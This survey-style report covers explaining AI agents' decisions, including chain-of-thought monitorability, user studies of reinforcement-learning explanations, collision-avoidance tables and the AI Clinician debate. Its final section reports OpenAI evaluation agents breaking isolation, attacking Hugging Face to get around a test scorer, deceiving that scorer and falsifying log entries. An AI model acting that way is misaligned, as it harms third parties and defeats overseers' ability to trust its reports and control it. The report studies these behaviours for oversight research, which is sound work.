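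Safety researchers read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour, which is less demanding than explaining an action, because a text that reveals an intention to cheat is useful even if it omits many of the reasons. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this monitoring promising but imperfect, warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), an investigator of the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face said that the inquiry would have been much harder without chains of thought.

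In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take its reported architecture further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. A later version was even harder to monitor in some tests, according to a company document quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

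OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why this happens, using two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Better basic language prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

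Developers may be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a chain of thought for making the model's output easier to predict. The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable, for example by training them to reason more briefly. Monitoring improved in all three.

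This should help a monitor predict what a model will do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model gives its real reason. A monitor that reads "It is hot, so I will recommend treatment" can correctly predict the recommendation, even if the model changed it because of the salesman's remark.

### When a language model writes the decision model

We can have a language model write an explicit decision model and let another program make the choice, so that we don't have to trust the language model's account of its own choice. Young mentions an early version by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a program, which is then run. This guarantees that the program produced the answer, but it only works for questions that can be translated into a program.

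Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, apply the idea to *partially observable* Markov decision processes, in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. A robot searching for an object, for example, doesn't know where the object is. Its decision model needs the rewards and the probabilities for the starting state, the effects of each action and what the robot will observe.

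The language model proposes short programs for these parts. Curtis and colleagues test the programs against recorded data, and the language model uses the feedback to correct its programs. A planner can then use the finished model to choose actions. In simple test problems, simulated grid worlds and two search tasks with real robots, this approach could work better than learning tables of probabilities, imitating examples or letting the language model plan directly.

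Researchers often call a program that predicts the results of actions a *code world model*. For the barley problem, part of one might look like this:

```
def infection_risk(hot, treated):
    risk = 0.5 if hot else 0.05
    return 0.2 * risk if treated else risk
```

Anyone who can read a little code can see the program's assumptions, and a computer can test them. Suppose the farm's records show that 8 of 40 untreated fields became infected in hot seasons. If the risk were 50% and the fields were independent, the chance of 8 or fewer infections would be less than 1 in 10,000. The language model should therefore lower its estimate of the risk, perhaps to 20%. Treatment would still be worthwhile, but the expected gain would fall from 22 to 2.8.

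The records of untreated fields cannot be used to check the 0.2 on the last line, which would mean that fungicide removes four fifths of the risk. Old records of treated fields can mislead, as in the earlier example. Until somebody runs a trial, the number is based on whatever the language model learned from its training text.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, prompt a language model to work through a decision in several steps based on decision theory. Asking the model directly for a decision often gave poor results, especially for complex problems. The step-by-step procedure was up to 40% more accurate than competing methods. Liu and colleagues describe the process as auditable by people because a reader can inspect the intermediate steps, though the estimates in those steps may still be wrong.

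Suppose a language model writes the full barley model, and a planner recommends treatment because treating is worth 82 and doing nothing is worth 60. A person could check each part of that reason as follows.

| Part of the reason | How to check it | What may still rest on the language model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 82 is the value of treating and 60 of doing nothing | Repeat the calculation | Nothing, given the model |
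| Half of untreated fields become infected in hot seasons | Compare with farm records | Risks in conditions the records don't cover |
| Fungicide removes four fifths of the risk | Run a trial | Cause and effect, if nobody has run a trial |
| A healthy crop is worth 100 and an infected one 20 | Ask the farmer and look up prices | Any preference it guessed |
| Nothing else matters to the decision | Look for results the model cannot explain | Any variable it left out |

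Unlike the simulated farmer who didn't know about fungus, a language model was probably trained on text about crop diseases and can suggest the missing variable without waiting for an expert. But it can also suggest irrelevant variables or give the wrong probabilities, so its suggestions need the same caution as advice from a fallible expert.

Hints can still influence a decision made this way. If the farmer's question mentions the salesman, the language model may write 0.5 instead of 0.1. The planner's reason for treating would then be faithful to the model but would not explain why the number was so high. However, the influence has to pass through a number the farmer can see and compare with the records. The farmer can also delete the mention of the salesman, ask for the model again and see which numbers change.

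This protection disappears if the language model can override the planner. If the model rewrites the planner's comparison as a friendly paragraph for the farmer, somebody has to check that the paragraph still gives the planner's reasons.

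## Experiments with people who receive the explanations

An explanation can state an agent's reasons correctly and still leave the person who receives it no better at judging the agent's advice. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people can then do, though the usual measures don't always give consistent results.

| What researchers measure | What they might ask the barley farmer | What a good score leaves open |
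|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the agent do next season? | Whether the farmer knows the reason or only the rule |
| Choice between agents | Which of these two agents would you use? | Whether the farmer learned anything beyond which one does better |
| Fault finding | What made the agent fail? | Whether the farmer could find a different fault |
| Reliance | Will you follow this recommendation? | Whether the farmer would also follow a bad one |
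| Satisfaction or trust | Is the explanation clear? Do you trust the agent? | Whether the explanation is true |

### Predicting the agent's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars, which split the agent's reward into types and show a bar for each. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanations, and the others got saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

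People who had both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who had neither. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not, the bars also had a significant effect. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

However, no explanation was consistently best for helping people predict the agent's actions. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did worse than guessing. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while one person with neither correctly expected an attack on the enemy in the worst health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17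 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations based on cause and effect. The agent played a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which, and a program then learns from the agent's experience how strongly each action changes them. In one example, a user asks why the agent did not build barracks. The program's answer is that building supply depots was more desirable, because the agent needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

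The agent's policy still chooses the action, so this explanation is post-hoc. To check it, Madumal and colleagues used the learned equations to predict the agent's actions. The simplest version was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

The researchers divided 120 online participants evenly into four groups. After watching five clips with their group's type of explanation, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

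| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little from watching. The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than the two lowest-scoring conditions, but the detailed ones were not. The third condition used a template from Khan and colleagues. The template's example sentence omits the expected visit counts and the comparison with other actions that their full method provides, so the poor result is only weak evidence against that method.

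Smaller studies suggest the same. In *CausalXRL* (2026), which also uses causal graphs to explain a strategy game, people with a graph for the current decision got 8 of 8 predictions right, and people without one got 4 of 8. Even if all 16 answers were independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. *RACCER* (2023) compared two methods for generating counterfactual examples. People predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy after seeing examples from one method and 71% after seeing examples from the other.

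Prediction is a limited test for our purposes, because a farmer who has learned only the rule "treat in hot seasons" can pass it.

### Choosing the better agent

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between three Pac-Man agents. One learned from the ordinary score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

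The 133 participants watched a short video of each agent, made up of five moments from its games. For half of the participants, the researchers picked the moments at random. For the rest, a program picked moments that differed from one another and in which the agent valued its best action far above its second-best. VIPER similarly emphasizes states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. Half of each group also saw saliency maps as green highlights on the video. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. They received a small payment for picking the higher scorer.

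| Moments in the video | Correct choices without saliency maps | Correct choices with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| Important | 70% | 71% |

Participants who saw only random moments scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without saliency maps, showing important moments instead of random ones helped significantly. Adding the maps had no significant effect, although they may have helped a little with random moments. Important moments also helped participants identify the objects that mattered most to each agent, but saliency maps did not.

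Most participants never mentioned the green highlights when they justified their answers. People may find saliency maps hard to read. In an earlier Pac-Man experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people judged whether a saliency map belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second, where guessing would give 50%.

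### Finding out what went wrong

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains a failure by showing how the world would have had to differ for the agent to act as the user wanted. For example, if an agent managing a barley crop left it untreated and the farmer wanted it treated, the explanation might be a picture of the same field with a higher thermometer reading.

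Singh and colleagues base their agent on Dreamer, which has a world model that predicts the state following each action. They add a *reverse world model*, trained on the same experience in reverse order, which predicts the earlier state from the action and the state that followed. The user names the action they wanted the agent to take, the ordinary model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model works back from there to a suitable starting state.

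Bayes' rule shows what such a model learns. If $d(s)$ is how often the agent was in state $s$ during training, then

$$\Pr(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; d(s).$$

The middle factor is the agent's tendency to choose $a$ in $s$, which is what the user wants to know. But a state can also rank first because the agent was often there, or because the action reliably leads from there to $s'$. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to put the agent in the suggested state and see whether it takes the action, a test that Singh and colleagues do not describe.

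The researchers tested whether the pictures help people. The agent makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a world resembling the game Minecraft. They trained the agent in one fixed layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or wasted time. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then picked the object from one list and what had happened to it from another, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

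| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it did need | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it did need | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it did need | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is a large improvement, and people with the pictures took no longer to answer. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that it could not cope with change. The layout it expected was therefore close to the original, and participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures. Finding such a fault is useful to someone repairing a robot, but it is easier than working out how an agent weighs its options. The other group received no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that these pictures work better than other explanations. Singh and colleagues also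 hope people could use the pictures to change an agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but they have not yet tested this.

Some of Anderson and colleagues' participants found a different kind of fault in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to expect these penalties while it was still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units. After training, it attacked its own side only when it had no other option, so the fault was hard to see from its behaviour. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. So reward bars can help people notice a mistaken expectation, although most people who saw them missed this one.

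### Following a readable policy by hand

The studies above explain policies that people cannot read. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Silva and colleagues, examines whether people find a readable policy easier to use than a network. The researchers train a soft tree that uses a weighted sum of the variables at each fork. They then convert it into an ordinary tree by keeping only the variable with the largest weight at each fork and the most favoured action at each leaf. They also produce *rule lists*, which are trees where one answer to every test leads directly to an action.

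On cart-pole, the conversion lowered the tree's average score only slightly, from 500 to 499.5. On lunar lander, the score fell from 97.9 to −88, while a neural network scored 87.7.

In a user study, 15 people received a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network as policies for the cart-pole task. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations and then rated it. They rated the tree and the rule list significantly more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished significantly faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

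Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many answers were correct. Their result confirms that a small tree is easier to trace than a network, but it doesn't show whether people who traced the tree understood how it balances the pole. The study did not include the lunar lander tree, which would have been a harder test.

Mishra, Soni and colleagues, in *Why?* (2022), fit a decision tree to an agent's policy and use it to answer questions such as "When is this action taken?" They conclude that visual answers promoted trust and understanding better than text did. Their three test problems included recommending drugs for HIV patients.

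### Reasons for moves the agent never chose

Researchers led by Upol Ehsan at Georgia Tech trained a network to produce natural-sounding explanations. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), 60 people played the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and explained each move aloud. The researchers collected more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. The network learned to turn a game position and a move into a sentence, much as a translation program turns French into English.

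Another 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one human explanation the researchers had picked as the best, and one human explanation picked at random. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with four statements about each explanation, including that it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's explanations scored well above the randomly picked human ones and below the best human ones.

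But the moves in this experiment came from human players, so the network's sentences played no part in choosing them, and there was no agent whose reasons they could describe. Participants still rated how well the sentences explained an agent's behaviour, and they had more confidence in a character whose explanations showed foresight and awareness of danger. This clearly shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

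The computer scientist Joyce Chai likewise said in a Communications of the ACM news report that the Georgia Tech explanations justify the agent's actions but are not meant to explain how it chose them.

### Doctors using an explicit probabilistic model

*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) tested explanations from an explicit model, ALARM, a Bayesian network of 37 variables that interprets monitor readings during surgery. Suermondt and Cooper's program INSITE shows which findings support or contradict ALARM's conclusion and traces the chains of reasoning that connect the findings to it.

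Six doctors training in anaesthesia and seven final-year medical students each assessed ten cases. They wrote down their diagnosis and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM and answered again. Each person had INSITE's explanations for half the cases, which gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

| Change after consulting ALARM | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
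| Added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses made up a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| Chose more confident actions | 19 | 31 |
| Chose less confident actions | 10 | 4 |

The main benefit was that people made fewer new mistakes. They also seemed more critical of ALARM, giving its model of the situation a low rating in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without, although this difference was not significant. So the explanations may have helped people see the network's limits while making better use of its advice.

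The results come from only 13 people, and repeated answers from the same person are not independent. More importantly, Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM gave the correct diagnosis, so that it would not mislead anyone. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations help people notice when ALARM is wrong.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a program gives the right advice on treatment for 80% of barley fields. Without an explanation, the farmer follows 70% of its recommendations, good and bad alike, and does the opposite otherwise. The share of correct decisions is

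$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62 .$$

With a merely persuasive explanation, the farmer follows more of the recommendations, 90%, again for good and bad alike. Correct decisions rise to 74%, but the farmer catches 10% of the program's mistakes, down from 30%. A more informative explanation might lead the farmer to follow 90% of the good advice and only 40% of the bad, which gives 84% correct decisions. An experiment that used only good advice would find no difference between these two explanations.

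Later experiments in intensive care did include bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients, saw an AI system's suggestions, and could then change their prescriptions. They changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%), so the advice was influential. But that figure combines responses to safe and unsafe suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a similar set-up with six sepsis cases, a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of what was safe.

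Even when an experiment includes unsafe advice, participants might change a dose because of the recommendation, the explanation or both. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare advice with and without an explanation, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues did in their dosing experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023).

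Twenty years after the anaesthesia study, Šutovský (2013) wrote in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* that he knew of no other experiment on how explanations of a Bayesian network affect people's decisions. His own experiment tested explanations of disease-outbreak warnings.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Across these studies, people's ratings do not reliably show what they have learned. In the StarCraft II experiment, causal explanations improved participants' predictions, but participants did not rate these explanations significantly higher for helping them understand, and their trust in the agent did not change significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case more trust would have been a mistake.

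In the Pac-Man experiment, videos of important moments helped people choose the better agent but did not make them significantly more satisfied with the videos. In the Frogger experiment, however, people gave good ratings to sentences that could not have taught them anything about an agent's reasons.

Singh and colleagues found that fault finding, satisfaction and trust all improved, and that people who were given the pictures found the task less demanding. But the agent had performed badly in every video, so higher trust may not have been appropriate. Participants may have been rating the error reports more than the agent.

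### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments used simplified games to keep the explanations manageable. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because full StarCraft II offers roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions, and participants would have paid attention to different decisions. Madumal and colleagues needed a person to draw the causal graph, which is practical for nine variables but much harder for hundreds. Even in Anderson's small game, two explanations at once overwhelmed some people, and a larger problem would give them more to read.

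Games also provide clear right answers, because researchers know which agent scored higher and what it did next. But in the intensive-care simulation, doctors with identical information prescribed widely different doses before they saw any advice, so agreement with a single "correct" dose would be a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

*State2Explanation* (2023) measured people's own performance, and its result has more practical promise. Participants played three scored games of Connect 4 or lunar lander, spent time with a well-trained agent, and then played three more. Explaining the agent's play in terms of concepts significantly improved their scores. A doctor or a farmer would also want to know whether an explanation leads to better decisions.

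None of these experiments gave one group an explicit decision model and another group an explained deep policy for the same task. Silva and colleagues come closest, but they compared a tree with a simplified network, and neither included the expected consequences of an action. Suermondt and Cooper compared one explicit model with and without explanations.

The barley problem could be used for a direct comparison in which one group of farmers sees the decision model and another sees reward bars from a trained network that makes the same choices. Both groups would then say what the agent should do if the price of fungicide tripled, when treatment would still be worth the price, or quadrupled, when it would not. In some trials, the researchers could make both agents overestimate the risk of infection and give everyone the farm's records. The decisive measure would be how often each group rejected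 the bad recommendations without rejecting the good ones.

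## Cases from aviation, medicine and an AI security incident

Most of the evidence so far comes from games, simulations and invented problems. The cases in this section involve aircraft systems, hospital records and a real attack on a company. A single case can disprove a general claim, such as the claim that an explicit model always makes an agent's actions readable, but it cannot show how often something happens or, without a comparison, that a different design would have done better.

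### Aircraft collision warnings from a table of costs

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of a possible mid-air collision and advise how to avoid it. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), ACAS Xa gives vertical advice, such as to climb, and is meant to replace the existing system, TCAS II. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns.

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), ACAS X chooses advisories with a table of numbers, computed from a Markov decision process, instead of hand-written rules. The states describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and the actions are the available advisories. The transition probabilities allow for uncertainty about what happens next, and the costs penalize collisions and unnecessary advisories. Dynamic programming then computes the total expected cost of each advisory in each state, assuming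 that the system picks the lowest-cost advisory from then on. These totals are action values, expressed as costs instead of rewards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. The standard way to allow for sensor errors is to average the costs over several possible states, weighted by how likely each one is.

Every number in the table therefore follows from an explicit model, but there are too many numbers to read. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables for ACAS Xu: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Horizontal conflicts have five possible advisories (a weak or strong turn to either side, or none). Even with only ten values for each of the six measurements,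 the table would need 25 million numbers.

A single entry also explains little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 1 to each advisory. Doing nothing carries a 0.5% risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 5. Advising a climb cuts the risk to 0.1%, so its expected penalty is 2, including the advisory. The system therefore advises the climb. But the number alone is ambiguous, as with the office robot's action values, because 2 could also mean two advisories and no risk of collision.

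Because the model is explicit, engineers can calculate the missing part separately. If $\pi$ is the rule for choosing advisories, the probability $p(s)$ of an eventual collision satisfies

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p(s'),$$

with $p = 1$ for a collision and $p = 0$ once the aircraft have passed each other safely. Doing this for each possible first advisory would give a consequence explanation: climbing now reduces the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%.

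The size of the table is also a problem for the aircraft's computer. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) considers several ways to shrink it, including decision trees that merge similar entries. These trees save storage, but a pilot could not follow them as policies. A neural network can also approximate the table. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), this cuts storage by a factor of 1,000 with comparable performance in simulation.

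But the network only approximates the costs, so it may choose a different advisory than the table does when two advisories have similar costs. A wrong choice could steer one aircraft towards the other. Researchers can still use the explicit model to check the network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* applies *model checking* to collision-avoidance networks, which here means calculating how likely a controller is to reach a dangerous state. The true risk may be higher than calculated, though, if pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes.

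The open-source networks that researchers commonly test are proof-of-concept versions inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, so results for them do not certify the systems installed on aircraft.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip to raise the patient's blood pressure, and may add vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

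In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented an agent that recommends doses of both. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to Nagendran and colleagues, who later used it in their dosing experiment with doctors. The researchers built the agent in these steps:

1. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks.
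2. They grouped similar blocks into 750 clusters, which became the states.
3. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. They estimated from the records how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. The full table has about 14 million entries.
5. They set a reward of 100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

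Without discounting, if a share $m$ of patients die under a policy, the policy's value is $100 - 200m$. A value of 40, for example, means that 30% die.

No neural network chooses the treatment. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards are all explicit, so other researchers could dispute them one at a time. Jeter, Josef and colleagues did so in February 2019 in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski and colleagues replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

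#### What the clusters hide

Blood pressure can change within minutes, and vasopressors act almost at once. Suppose a patient's pressure is 75 for three and a half hours, then falls to 50 for half an hour until a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that four-hour block is about 72, above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that the agent could learn from such blocks to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

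The clusters also don't capture trends, so two patients with the same readings can be in the same state even if one is recovering and the other is deteriorating. The agent has to recommend the same treatment for both, and a doctor who asked why would learn only that the patient was in, say, state 517.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse. They called it an initial trade-off between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes, and said later versions might use shorter intervals.

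More detailed patient states may not be enough. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2020 study by Killian and colleagues in which even powerful models of patients' histories could not accurately separate patients by mortality.

#### Which reward to use

Jeter and colleagues objected that the agent is rewarded only for long-term survival, so it may not learn how doses affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival, and that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Because the reward was written down, the two groups could debate which medical goal the agent should aim for.

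#### Grading a policy that nobody has followed

The researchers could not try the new policy on patients, so they estimated its value from patients whom doctors had already treated. Their method, *importance sampling*, gives each patient $i$ a weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\mu$ is how often doctors chose the recorded action in that state and $\pi$ is how often the new policy would choose it. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors did something the new policy would never do have a weight of zero.

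This can produce absurd results. In most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built, a policy of never giving any drugs scored better than the doctors. Suppose, for example, that 60 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and 95% of them survive. Another 40 are severely ill, all receive drugs, and 60% survive. The doctors' overall survival rate is 81%. The no-drug policy is graded only on the 60 mild cases, so its estimated rate is 95%, even though nobody knows how the severe cases would fare without drugs.

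Jeter and colleagues suspected that the AI policy benefited in the same way, by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their policy was nothing like the no-drug policy, since it recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave. This answers the charge that the agent simply withholds treatment, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates might be biased and that evaluating a policy from old records is very difficult.

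They also tested the transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. But these simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually chose, so the close match provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors treated patients differently.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* summarises a related concern raised by Jeter and colleagues. In severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently low estimated values, while a rare treatment may have a high but unreliable estimate. An agent that picks the treatment with the highest estimate may recommend the rare one. Komorowski and colleagues had restricted their agent to treatments that doctors chose relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

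That leaves 237 states in which 5% or fewer had. If the blocks were spread evenly, each state would contain roughly 330, and 5% of that is about 16. If the true survival rate were 80%, an estimate from 16 independent patients would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

#### What the experts settled

Jeter and colleagues based one criticism of the agent on their own re-creation of it, which used one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the re-creation recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues rightly objected that one patient's case from a different model proves nothing about theirs.

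The two sides came closest to agreeing about explanations. The original paper had called the agent's decisions clinically interpretable because a separate model could predict from sensible medical variables whether the agent would give a drug. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this model describes the policy in general and does not explain an individual dose. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that the model did not make decisions interpretable for an individual patient.

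The decision model contains an expected return for each of the 25 treatments in every state, so a doctor could also have compared the recommended dose with the alternatives. This comparison would have been faithful to the model, but its accuracy would still have depended on the clusters and the old records.

Komorowski and colleagues described the system as nowhere near ready for clinical use and called for prospective trials. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still called evaluation a severe challenge for learned sepsis policies, because sepsis is poorly understood. They proposed a reward that includes both indicators from treatment guidelines and factors in mortality, which is close to what Jeter and colleagues had wanted.

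### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The language-model agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had no explicit decision model to examine. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and written reasoning. The researchers published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

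METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to want mainly to understand how the test was scored. Stealing the answers is a more obvious guess at their motive, since OpenAI said in July that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face hosted the test's data and solutions, according to trackr.live's second-hand account, *The Hugging Face Attacker Was an OpenAI Eval Agent That Broke Containment*.

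The agents' situation supports this. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They had already worked out the answers the test expected, but they thought an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for not finding the answers properly, so they still needed a way around the scorer.

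The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. So even if their stated reason was faithful, it depended on a false belief, as when the barley farmer treats a crop because of an overestimated risk.

#### The evidence about motive

METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives.

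| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both top motives, so these counts barely distinguish between them. METR's conclusion depends more on a second classification, which assigned each agent one main motive. This was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that the investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully.

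Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Occasionally an agent gave something like a consequence explanation. One considered tampering with the scoring process but decided against it, because tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. A few sentences earlier, it had put the risk at more than 10%. Both figures support the same choice, but an explicit model would have used a single risk estimate, and a reader could have asked where it came from.

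#### How sure the investigators could be

The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They spent six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

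The records were incomplete, and the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes otherwise.

Even complete records would show only what the agents wrote, and the hint experiments showed that what a model writes can omit what changed its answer. The agents' messages and actions provide some independent support, since much of their joint work before the attack was meant to deceive the scorer.

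A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could put new copies of the agents in a sealed simulation, tell half of them that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether that half attacks less often. METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

The investigation also did not cover how the agents had come to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months to establish.
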